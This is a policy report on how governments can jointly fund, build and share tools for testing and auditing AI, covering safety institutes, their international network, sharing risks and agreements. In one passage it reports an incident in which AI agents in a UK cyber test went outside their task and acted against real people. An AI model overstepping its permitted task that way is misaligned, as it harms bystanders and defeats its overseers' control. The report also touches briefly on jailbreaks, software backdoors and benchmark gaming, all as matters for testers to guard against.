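# How governments can jointly fund, build and share tools for evaluating and auditing AI systems

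## What the tools are and what governments already share

An AI evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Since November 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test the most advanced systems, in some cases before a company releases them. These bodies are usually called AI safety institutes, though their official names vary. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a group of them, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Most of the software and test material in use comes from one country, which shared it with others. In joint development, two or more governments would instead choose a tool together and split the cost and labour, and each could run and change the result. Governments have long developed military aircraft and particle accelerators this way, but on AI tests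 they have mostly exchanged findings and borrowed each other's software.

### The parts of an evaluation

A test of whether a model can find security flaws in software might use a test set of a hundred programs, each with a flaw that the evaluators already know about, along with the right answer and a scoring rule for each. The test harness is the software that gives the model one program at a time, carries out the actions the model requests, and records and scores the results. Those actions happen in a sandbox, an isolated computer where the model can run and attack the program without reaching anything outside.

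Elicitation covers the prompts, tools and training that evaluators use to get a model's best performance. A model with one attempt and no debugging tools may miss a flaw that it would find with ten attempts and a debugger, so a low score can result from weak elicitation or from a weak model. Scoring may be mechanical, such as checking whether the target program crashes, or it may need judgement, such as when the model describes a flaw in prose. A written procedure specifies the model version, the number of attempts and the settings so that others can repeat the test. A government can share any of these parts without sharing the rest.

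A published case shows how much design goes into each part. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether AI agents, meaning models that act through software tools over many steps, leak sensitive data during 12 routine office and customer-service tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. The agent reasoned about its next step, called a tool, read the result and repeated the cycle until it finished or hit a limit. A second model played the human user. Most of the tools were local copies of ordinary services such as databases and code repositories, so the testers could plant their own data, adjust the dates and keep the agent off the internet. The messaging service Slack was hard to copy, so the agent posted to a real Slack workspace.

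The two institutes wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no scoring criteria for each task and had another model judge many of them from the record of the agent's actions. They preferred factual wording because a criterion about whether any email disclosed an access key leaves the judge less room for error than one about "sensitive information". An agent that fails before sending an email cannot leak anything in it and would look safe. Baek and colleagues therefore left criteria out of the safety score when the agent didn't get far enough to be tested on them, and reported separately how often this happened. None of the three agents they tested finished every task both correctly and safely.

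The institutes have made the most progress in agreeing on the written procedure. Members of the Network hold that evaluators should state the objective before designing a test, describe the elicitation for each evaluation, check transcripts for faults and report uncertainty, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in February 2026. But members could not agree on how flexible a report template should be, or on how much of a method evaluators should publish when it might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

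### What an audit adds

An audit is a check, by someone other than the developer, of whether claims about an AI system or its developer are true. Unlike an evaluation, it starts from a claim. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncovering information about a system from verifying a claim that somebody has already made about it. For example, finding out what data a model was trained on is assessment, while confirming or refuting that a given model was trained on a given dataset is verification.

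The evaluation in the software-flaw test produces a score. Suppose the developer announces that its model found 4 flaws in 100, and that the model on sale is the one it tested. An auditor could check the first claim by rerunning the test. Checking the second would take different tools, such as access to the developer's records and a way to confirm that two copies of a model are identical. Bucknall and colleagues also list "verifiable audits" as a research field, meaning audits whose reported results others can check. This matters when governments share audit results, because a government that did not take part in an audit has to decide whether to believe the auditor.

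Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, argue that an independent auditor needs the freedom to choose methods and report findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the equipment, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep doing so. An outside auditor can lack any of these. For example, an institute that is free to publish whatever it likes may lack the practical ability to run tests because it depends on another country's computers. Leading AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, but access alone does not make the results useful, a problem that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses.

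### The institutes and the Network

TIME reported that the United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the AI summit the UK hosted, and that other countries followed within months. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 commentary on the OECD's AI policy website, lists three functions for them: evaluating systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers.

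Government bodies that evaluate AI have different powers. The EU's AI Office is both a regulator and a technical body, and can request information from developers and impose sanctions. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to compel a company to hand over a model and relies on goodwill. A joint audit tool that depended on a right to see a developer's records would therefore suit the AI Office better than UK AISI.

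Names and missions have changed too. UK AISI was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) and then, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. That month, the US administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A foreign partner's counterparts, and the department they answer to, may therefore change before a shared tool is finished.

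The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the Network at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Italy and Germany had signed its founding statement and looked like possible members, but that September the US government announced that Kenya would take the final place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. They were, and still are, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed four priorities: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to interpreting test results, and wider inclusion and information sharing.

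In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" and "institutes" from its title and took its present name. The UK became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The narrower focus on measurement gave members with different politics something they could all agree on. British officials spoke of helping partners to develop rigorous tests, while NIST, the US standards agency that houses US CAISI, describes the US aim as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The Network had finished its first guidance document by its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International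 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, keeping results comparable, improving elicitation step by step, and logging and debugging.

### Five degrees of cooperation

Cooperation can range from a ministers' statement to a shared engineering team. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they pursue shared goals jointly. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 nations and the EU affirmed common intentions for AI without undertaking joint work. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the UK and US institutes. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that scholars use the terms differently, but the distinction is useful for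 evaluation tools, where it helps to separate five degrees of cooperation.

| Degree | What the governments do | In the software-flaw test | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | Tell each other methods, findings or warnings | One institute reports which models found flaws, and how it tested them | Coordination |
| Using a partner's tool | One builds a tool and the other runs it | One institute runs its own tasks on the other's harness | Coordination |
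| Testing together | Plan and carry out one exercise, with tools that each already has | Both test the same model and compare scores | Collaboration |
| Funding together | Pay for the same programme of work | Both pay for new test programs | Coordination if each pays its own researchers, collaboration if they share a budget |
| Building together | Design and build one tool | Engineers from both countries write one harness, and both can change it | Collaboration |

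The order runs from least to most commitment, but governments need not follow it. For example, two treasuries can share a budget even if their institutes have never tested a model together.

Most current practice sits in the first two rows. The Network's guidance is an exchange of information, and so is most of the agreement that Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promise regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, but promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement mentions no joint budget or tool. Borrowing is well established. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes already use Inspect, the open-source harness that UK AISI built. Using it saves a new institute from writing its own harness, but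 Britain still controls the design.

Joint testing has a shorter record. The Network has published three joint exercises. The latest covered AI agents, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) lists nine participating members, led by Singapore and the UK. Although collaborative, these exercises left the tools unevenly distributed. Adan and colleagues coded each member's documented role and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models, while Kenya moved from labelling data to designing tasks but had no documented run of its own.

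Governments and private funders have mostly financed this work separately. At its 2024 launch, the Network announced more than $11 million for a joint research agenda on synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound generated by AI. That total combined separate national and philanthropic commitments. Australia and South Korea each funded their own research, at about $1.4 million and $1.8 million a year, and the United States set aside $3.8 million, which also covered broader capacity building in countries receiving its aid. Three private funders supplied another $4.25 million. The pledges reach the announced total if the Australian and Korean sums are counted for one year each. Under Bucknall and colleagues' definitions, this is coordination. The money paid for research, and the stated aims did not include a shared evaluation tool. The Alignment Project, a research fund led by UK AISI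 with the Canadian institute among its partners, comes closer to joint funding, but it supports research on making AI systems behave as intended.

The last row is nearly empty. In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues observed that the two harnesses in the Network's pilot test, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, were not products of international cooperation. Published sources up to November 2026 show no harness that two governments have since built as one product, and no evaluation tool that they have financed from a common budget. The 2024 OECD commentary describes a British and American commitment to joint work that included developing comprehensive suites of evaluations, but no jointly built suite appears in the published record.

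The Singapore and South Korea data-leak test comes closest to a jointly built tool. The two institutes designed the scenarios together and agreed on the scoring criteria and the main features of the agent software. They then built separate test environments to see whether the choice of environment affected the findings. In the Korean version, the agent calls the simulated user as one of its tools; in the Singaporean version, the surrounding software alternates turns between the two. On a smaller scale, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation for a test that others led in the Network's exercise on agents. Governments have therefore begun to write test material together, which is part of a tool, but they do not appear to have jointly built the software that runs it.

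Institutes do build tools with outside companies. In October 2026 the US firm Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale developed it under a research agreement with US CAISI, and no foreign government took part. According to FedScoop, the government chose the subject and Scale supplied the capacity to build the test. This first product appeared about twenty months after the partners announced their agreement.

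This picture could be missing secret work, since a tool that allies built for classified use might not appear in any public record. Britain and Canada intend to send sensitive reporting on AI through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

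## Deciding whether to build together, and which tools

Two governments that need the same evaluation tool can build it together, one can build it and publish it for the other to use, or each can build its own. The best choice depends on what the tool costs, how soon they need it and how much harm it could do if it spread. The best choice can therefore differ between a harness and the test set that runs on it.

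### Building jointly, publishing or building separately

Joint building helps most when a tool needs more money or expertise than one country has. Bucknall and colleagues give this as one reason even rival states cooperate, citing the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor. In AI testing, the shortage is often of experts. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (2025), judged that few people were skilled at developing tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

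Language skills are also scarce. The Network's exercise on AI agents covered nine languages, and Adan and colleagues report that its automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Network has no Indian member. Kenyan staff worked on the Kiswahili data, but the scoring software belonged to the institutes leading the exercise. Adan and colleagues caution that it is impossible to tell from the records whether this division of work caused the errors. But speakers of a language are most likely to notice when a scorer misreads it, so there is good reason to involve them in designing the scorer as well as translating the questions.

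Joint work is slower, though. Thurnherr and colleagues list the burden of coordination as a disadvantage even when an institute pays a contractor to help develop a test. Coordination is probably harder between two governments, because neither can direct the other. ITER, the multinational fusion project, was nine years behind schedule when Bucknall and colleagues wrote about it. If serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would give the job to whoever can finish it fastest.

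That favours the second option, in which one government builds a tool and publishes it. The UK released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. The AI Safety Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* that he hoped other institutes would use it as a building block. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's main code, according to the AI Security Institute's announcement of its Engineering Playbook, a guide to building evaluation software. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. The institute chose that example to promote Inspect, but the number of outside contributors also suggests that publishing it worked.

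An adopter gives up some control over the design. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's framework, such as what counts as harm and which automated scorers to use, from authority over its content, such as the tasks or languages that participants add to someone else's framework. An adopter of Inspect has more freedom than a participant who only supplies content, because it can copy and change the code, but it then has to maintain the changed version itself.

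Building separately costs the most, but it lets governments catch each other's mistakes. Suppose a test has a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous ability. If two governments build their tests independently and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the ability only one time in a hundred. If they run the same test, both will miss the ability one time in ten, and their matching results will look like confirmation. Real teams fall somewhere in between, since they read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes.

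Shared settings can hide errors of this kind. The AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the field appears to be advancing. If two institutes used a shared harness with the same low limit, both would underestimate a model, and neither would have a conflicting score as a reason to recheck its result.

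Governments with separate tools can also keep testing when a partner has to stop. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a public institute could become a "single point of failure" if it lost funding. An incident can also interrupt testing. In 2026 UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one test went outside their task and acted against real people. A partner that relied on those evaluations would have had to wait for them to resume.

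Governments can combine these options. For example, they could use one harness for everyday work and rerun their most important tests on different software. They would then duplicate work only for results that might change a decision, such as whether a model is safe to release.

### Four risks of working with a partner

A partner may learn or gain something that a government would rather it didn't, so governments have more to consider than cost and speed. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in cooperating on AI safety.

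Joint work can advance AI capabilities in general, because some safety techniques also improve performance. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Joint work can also advance a rival's capabilities in particular, which matters most to a government that believes it is ahead. It can expose sensitive information about other technologies. For example, two governments studying how AI might attack digital infrastructure may have to describe their own infrastructure. Finally, it can give a partner the chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both countries will run.

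They then rate four areas of work against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI generally | Advances a rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
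| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and protocols (written procedures and standards) easier to share because partners can limit the work to what they all already know. Verification confirms properties the parties have named in advance, and protocols usually record existing practice.

Both areas carry risks. Developing verification equipment might require sharing details of a country's computer hardware, and a partner could build in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. With protocols, they worry mainly that states and companies will use standard-setting to favour their own interests.

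Infrastructure scores worse because it has many uses. A computing cluster meant for safety research could also train a harmful system, and connecting it to national facilities could reveal how those facilities work. Sharing a system is a partial safeguard, because partners have a better chance of noticing what a rival is doing with it. Evaluations carry different dangers. A test of cyber or weapons abilities can contain specialist knowledge, a partner can use the elicitation methods to improve its own models, and a joint test may give the partner privileged access to the model being tested.

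These ratings are experts' reasoned judgements, not measurements, and the four areas are broad. "Infrastructure", for example, includes both computing clusters and harnesses. The area as a whole is rated a moderate risk for exposing information, but Bucknall and colleagues say that harnesses such as Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot probably don't carry that risk. Similarly, a test for biased or false content reveals far less than a test of cyberattacks. A government therefore has to assess the particular tool it wants to build.

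The ratings also leave out benefits, which Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to study. This matters because part of what makes a protocol safe to share is that the partner already knows most of what is in it. Both sides could learn more from a joint cyber test, though it carries more risk.

### How the risks change between allies

Bucknall and colleagues wrote about geopolitical rivals, mainly the United States and China, but most joint testing so far has been among friendly governments. Their paper gives no ratings for allies, but the reasons behind its ratings suggest how they would change.

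Building tools with an ally carries about the same risk of advancing AI in general as building them with a rival. A technique that improves performance does so whoever helped develop it, although allies may find it easier to agree not to publish it. The danger of helping the partner is lower, because a friendly country's progress is less threatening and may even be welcome. Some danger remains, because the two countries' companies may compete and a rival could steal the technique from the partner with weaker security.

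The largest change is in sharing sensitive information. Allies often have agreed ways to exchange secrets, such as the Five Eyes channels, but only four of the Network's ten members belong to Five Eyes. Others, such as Japan, Kenya and France, would need another arrangement, so a tool that the UK and Canada can easily share with each other might be hard to share across the Network.

Allies are less likely to sabotage each other, but accidents and break-ins are no less likely. A hostile state that gets into one partner's systems could plant a backdoor in code that every partner runs, and each new partner gives attackers another way in. Allies therefore still need to review each other's code. Of the four areas, working with allies instead of rivals reduces the risks most for evaluations, because those risks come largely from sharing specialist knowledge and elicitation methods that a government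 might give an ally but not a rival. It makes little difference for protocols, where the risks are minimal with any partner.

The framework omits another risk of alliances, that a partner may withdraw something the other depends on. In 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The same caution applies to a test that runs only on a partner's computers. Access to models needs a separate agreement, but a government can reduce this risk for shared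 tools by insisting at the design stage on a complete copy of each one.

### How a test can become a development target

A test of dangerous abilities measures whether a model is getting more dangerous, which helps people trying to make models safer but also anyone trying to build a dangerous one. For example, a hostile laboratory that wants a model to break into computer networks could train several versions, test each, keep the one with the highest score and repeat. If software does the scoring, the laboratory could also use the score as the reward during training, so that the model learns from thousands of attempts without a person checking any of them. Bucknall and colleagues describe this danger as giving such an actor a "guiding measure".

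*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recommends scoring that others can reproduce, preferably by having software check what the agent produced. It also recommends tasks that match the steps of a pathway to harm, so that the results together show whether a model could complete the whole pathway. Both features help a government judge a threat, but they would also help a hostile developer find the step at which its model fails. The paper therefore also recommends minimising information hazards, meaning harm from spreading true information.

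Training towards a test does not always make a model more dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that developers can game a benchmark, or standard test, by raising the score without improving the underlying ability. The score can also rise because the test questions resembled the model's training data. Some tests that use genetic sequences can be solved from simple statistics, such as sequence length, and a model trained on such a test would mostly learn how to pass it. The better a test predicts real ability, the more useful it is to both a government and a hostile developer.

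Bucknall and colleagues rate the effect on AI capabilities as minimal to moderate, because evaluations contribute little compared with direct efforts to improve models. They give no example of a state using another's safety test to develop a dangerous ability. A group that can train models but lacks the experts to write a test would probably gain the most from doing this, since a leading laboratory can write its own. Some tests are also useful as targets. For example, a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests partly serves its purpose if companies compete to improve their scores on it.

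Elicitation methods are more sensitive than a harness because they directly improve a model's performance, while a harness just runs whatever prompt it is given. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Evaluators found it valuable, and developers have since built it into the standing instructions of some models. A partner that learned of a similar discovery through a joint test could use it the same day.

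### What researchers publish and what they withhold

A test may be kept secret because its contents could help someone cause harm, or because a company could prepare its model for the questions. These reasons call for different restrictions. UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, said in an early statement of its approach that it kept details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Scale AI's head of policy made a similar argument to FedScoop about DualChem, the company's chemistry test with US CAISI. He said governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they do well on familiar questions but not on new ones. Even a harmless test may therefore need some unpublished questions.

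Too much secrecy also makes a result hard to use. Canada's innovation department, ISED, says in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that disclosure is meant to help others interpret a result correctly, use it in decisions about releasing a system, judge the quality of the test and repeat it where feasible. A partner that receives only a score can do none of these reliably. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, most leading AI companies now run biosecurity evaluations that they keep private, so governments often face this problem with company results too.

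Recent work mostly proposes sharing some parts of a test more widely than others. The most detailed scheme is *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Under this scheme, the public would normally see the research question, general method, main findings and limitations, along with safe example tasks. Trusted experts and government agencies would also see detailed threat models, methods and analysis. Weaknesses in particular models, details of training data and private datasets would stay with those who need them for a decision, such as the developer or a national security agency.

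The Forum's scheme covers reports by companies, and its members also have commercial reasons to keep methods private, but its three levels resemble governments' options of publishing a tool, sharing it with partners or keeping it national. The level can also depend on the test's result. Naming the tested model is normally good practice, but the Forum would withhold the name if the test had found a way to exploit the model. Governments that agree in advance to publish a joint test should therefore reserve the right to delay some findings.

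The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether evaluators should publish their elicitation methods. Many wanted them to, but not enough agreed, so the scheme limits the details to trusted networks. It suggests that evaluators could still publish the hours they spent or the general kind of technique, such as giving the model tools. UK AISI records that the Network's members have left the same question open.

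Newer tests apply the same idea. *BioDisclose* (2026), which measures how much harmful biomedical detail a model reveals, offers its risk categories, scoring guide, analysis code and overall results to everyone. It replaces hazardous details in its prompts with placeholders and restricts access to the originals. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a model under Meta's safety framework, uses public biology tests, private tests of dual-use abilities, and private tests directly related to harmful agents or deliberate stand-ins for them.

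*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) rejects complete openness as the default for information about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Its criterion is whether a disclosure would reduce the effort, skill or resources an attacker needs. A jailbreak that works on many models deserves more caution than one that works on a single model, especially if some of those models are open-weight. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot fix every copy.

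### Sorting six tools

The table below applies the four risks to six tools that two allied governments might consider. The sorting is this report's own, since Bucknall and colleagues rated areas of work, not these tools. "Open" means anyone may have the tool, including rivals. "Partners only" means named institutes may hold and run it under an agreement. "National" means one government keeps it and at most tells its partners the results.

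A tool is open if its risks are minimal, or if publication helps to control the remaining risk. It is national if a leak alone would give someone dangerous knowledge. All other tools are shared only with partners. The table adds a "high" rating to the original scale because a single tool can be riskier than the average for its area.

| Tool | Advances AI generally | Advances the partner | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm | Mark |
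|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harness | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Moderate | Open |
| Multilingual refusal test | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Open |
| Cyber range | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Partners only |
| Biology question set | Moderate | Moderate | High | Moderate | National |
| Elicitation recipe | Moderate | High | Minimal | Minimal | Partners only |
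| Reporting template | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Open |

A general harness contains no dangerous questions, and good harnesses are already public. The main risk is that a contributor hides a backdoor in the code. Open code lets outsiders look for backdoors, but it also lets more people propose changes, so someone must check each change before accepting it. Any part that connects the harness to a classified system should stay out of the published version.

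The multilingual refusal test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests in several languages. It needs no answer key, and training a model to pass it will usually make the model safer. The governments should hold back some questions to tell whether the model has learned to refuse harmful requests in general or only to recognise the published wording. If they add working jailbreaks, they should share those only with partners, at least until developers have fixed the weakness.

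A cyber range is a practice network in which a model tries to carry out attacks. It can be used to train an attacker as well as to test one, and running it requires strong security. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that after its 2026 incident, UK AISI tightened controls on internet access, added monitoring during tests and reassessed how it designs them. A partner that received the range without similar controls could repeat the accident. The "partners only" mark assumes that the range uses an invented network. A copy of a country's real power or telephone system would reveal that country's weaknesses and should not be shared with other countries.

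The biology question set in the table asks about steps towards making a dangerous pathogen and includes the answers, so a leak would reveal them and spoil the test. A government could share less hazardous biology questions with partners. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that much of this work, such as testing how well a model helps someone to troubleshoot laboratory methods, needs no security clearance. They would keep tests based on classified weapons information inside government. With special technical arrangements, partners may still be able to run such a test without seeing its questions.

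An elicitation recipe is the clearest case in which the decision to share a tool depends on the partner. Sharing the recipe would also help an ally's developers, but without it the ally cannot interpret a low score. The benefit probably justifies sharing between allies that exchange scores. Governments should not share either the recipe or the cyber range with a rival. Export law may restrict sharing either one even between allies.

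Governments can share a blank reporting template with almost no risk, and two are already public. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It asks for at least one sample question and answer, but lets evaluators redact major parts if the rest still shows how difficult the task is. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a similar record for audits. A completed template may describe a serious weakness, so governments should decide separately who may read each report.

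The marks show which tools governments can share, but not which they should build together. Two allies would gain little from writing another general harness together, since they can adopt and improve Inspect. The multilingual refusal test is a better candidate, because no single country is likely to have all the language skills it needs and the material is safe enough for a first project. A cyber range could save more money, but the partners would have to trust each other's security before they began.

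## Choosing partners and writing the agreement

Between April 2024 and November 2026, governments announced at least eleven bilateral agreements or statements involving their AI institutes. Most cover exchanging information and methods, and none is a contract for building software, so two governments that want to build a tool together will have to write further terms.

### Forms of agreement

| Form | What it binds | Time to put in place | Money |
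|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial statement | Nothing in law | Shortest, since ministers need only agree the wording | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually nothing in law | Months | Possible, but the AI memoranda commit none |
| Project arrangement under an existing agreement | Both governments, on the existing agreement's terms | Months to years | Yes |
| Treaty that creates a new body | All member states, in international law | Years | Yes, through members' contributions |

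British and Norwegian ministers met at a conference in November 2026 and agreed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Cabinet Office. In it they commit to "explore" several areas, including sharing good practice in testing between UK AISI and AI Norway. A statement of intent doesn't oblige anyone to take the next step. In May 2024 Britain and Canada said they would work towards a memorandum of understanding in their *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Their renewal of October 2026 does not mention one.

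A memorandum of understanding usually adds named officials, procedures and a way to withdraw. The most detailed published example on AI is the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It gave each side 30 days to name the responsible officials and both sides 180 days to write a joint workplan. It creates no legal obligations. Governments can agree a memorandum quickly. The UK and the United States confirmed in November 2023 that they intended to work together, and agreed theirs on 1 April 2024, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024).

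The AI memoranda either rule out funding or don't mention it, but a memorandum can include funding, because what it can do depends more on its wording than its title. Britain, for example, joined the development of the F-35 fighter aircraft through a memorandum in 2001 and committed about $2 billion.

In a project arrangement, two agencies add a specific piece of work to an existing formal agreement between their governments. The older agreement usually settles general questions, such as who owns inventions, so the agencies can concentrate on the project. The United States has formal science agreements with Japan and South Korea. McKenzie (2025), in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*, reported that the Korean agreement had been renewed for ten years in 2023, while the Japanese one was close to expiring after an 18-month extension. Project arrangements can include funding. For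 example, US law on joint defence research requires the partners to share a project's costs equitably.

Work under an existing agreement can still be slow. Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department science official, told McKenzie that new cooperation might have to pass a full proposal and review process in each country, so results could take years. The State Department had also closed the office that negotiated and oversaw thousands of scientific agreements.

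A new treaty body takes the longest to set up. Twelve states signed the convention that created CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in July 1953, and it came into force in September 1954. Governments began formal negotiations on ITER in 2001, signed the agreement in 2006 and brought it into force in 2007. Both agreements created organisations that can hire staff, own equipment and collect contributions. This structure would suit a permanent joint testing laboratory, but it is far more than governments need for a single test set.

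For a first project such as the multilingual refusal test, a memorandum supplemented by a binding contract is probably enough. The Australia–Canada memorandum already allows for this because it leaves intellectual property to separate instruments, such as licensing and collaborative research agreements. The two institutes could sign one without renegotiating the memorandum.

### What the AI agreements promise

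Under the US–UK memorandum of April 2024, the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including the underlying methods and infrastructure, and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* adds that the partnership took effect immediately. The institutes would share information in accordance with national laws and contracts. The contract condition matters because an institute that tests a model before release may have promised the developer confidentiality, and a memorandum with a foreign partner does not cancel that promise.

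Britain and Canada promised more the following month. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), they agreed to arrange secondments and share computing, including UK AISI's priority access to a national computing facility, the UK AI Research Resource. The renewal that the Cabinet Office announced in October 2026 doesn't mention computing and gives more attention to standards, which the two governments want to make interoperable. It doesn't withdraw the earlier promises, but it says the governments will "explore" staff exchanges, which suggests that they don't yet have a working secondment scheme.

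Singapore signed two agreements in November 2024. The one with Britain covers joint development of testing frameworks and points towards later terms on information sharing and intellectual property (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance*, 2024). The one with the EU is an administrative arrangement between senior officials, and its subjects include joint tests of general-purpose models and the development of tools and benchmarks (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*, 2024).

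Australia signed memoranda with Canada in March 2026 and with Britain in May, while it was still setting up its own institute. The Canadian memorandum specifically allows joint projects to develop tools for testing AI. The British one covers information, joint research and support for the Network, according to the *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Government Technology's *UK & Australia agree MoU on AI security risks* reports that the British memorandum also prepares for staff exchanges.

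In autumn 2025 the United States signed broad technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea, each with a clause on the countries' AI institutes. Under the British deal, the two institutes are to work towards good practice in metrology (the science of measurement), improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange talent (White House, *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom). The clause in the Japanese deal refers to "refocusing" the institutes' partnership on promoting innovation and does not mention exchanging staff (Cabinet Office of Japan, *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, 2025). The Korean deal also includes joint work on measurement and standards, according to Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space*.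 In February 2026, about four months after signing that deal, the United States and South Korea agreed to set up a working group to carry it out, according to the Asia Business Daily (2026).

| Agreement | Information | Staff | Joint tests | Money | Jointly owned tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK, April 2024 | Yes | Explore exchanges | At least one | Not mentioned | Shared approach and infrastructure, ownership not mentioned |
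| UK–Canada, May 2024 | Yes | Exchanges and secondments | Not mentioned | None, but shared computing | Not mentioned |
| Singapore–UK, November 2024 | Yes | Not mentioned | Joint testing frameworks | Not mentioned | Ownership left for later terms |
| Singapore–EU, November 2024 | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Tools and benchmarks, ownership not mentioned |
| US–UK deal, September 2025 | Good practice | Exchange talent | Not mentioned | No commitment | Not mentioned |
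| US–Japan deal, October 2025 | Good practice | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No commitment | Not mentioned |
| Australia–Canada, March 2026 | Yes, except classified | Facilitate exchanges | Joint research | Each pays its own costs | Joint tool projects possible, ownership left for later terms |
| UK–Australia, May 2026 | Yes | Groundwork for exchanges | Joint research | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
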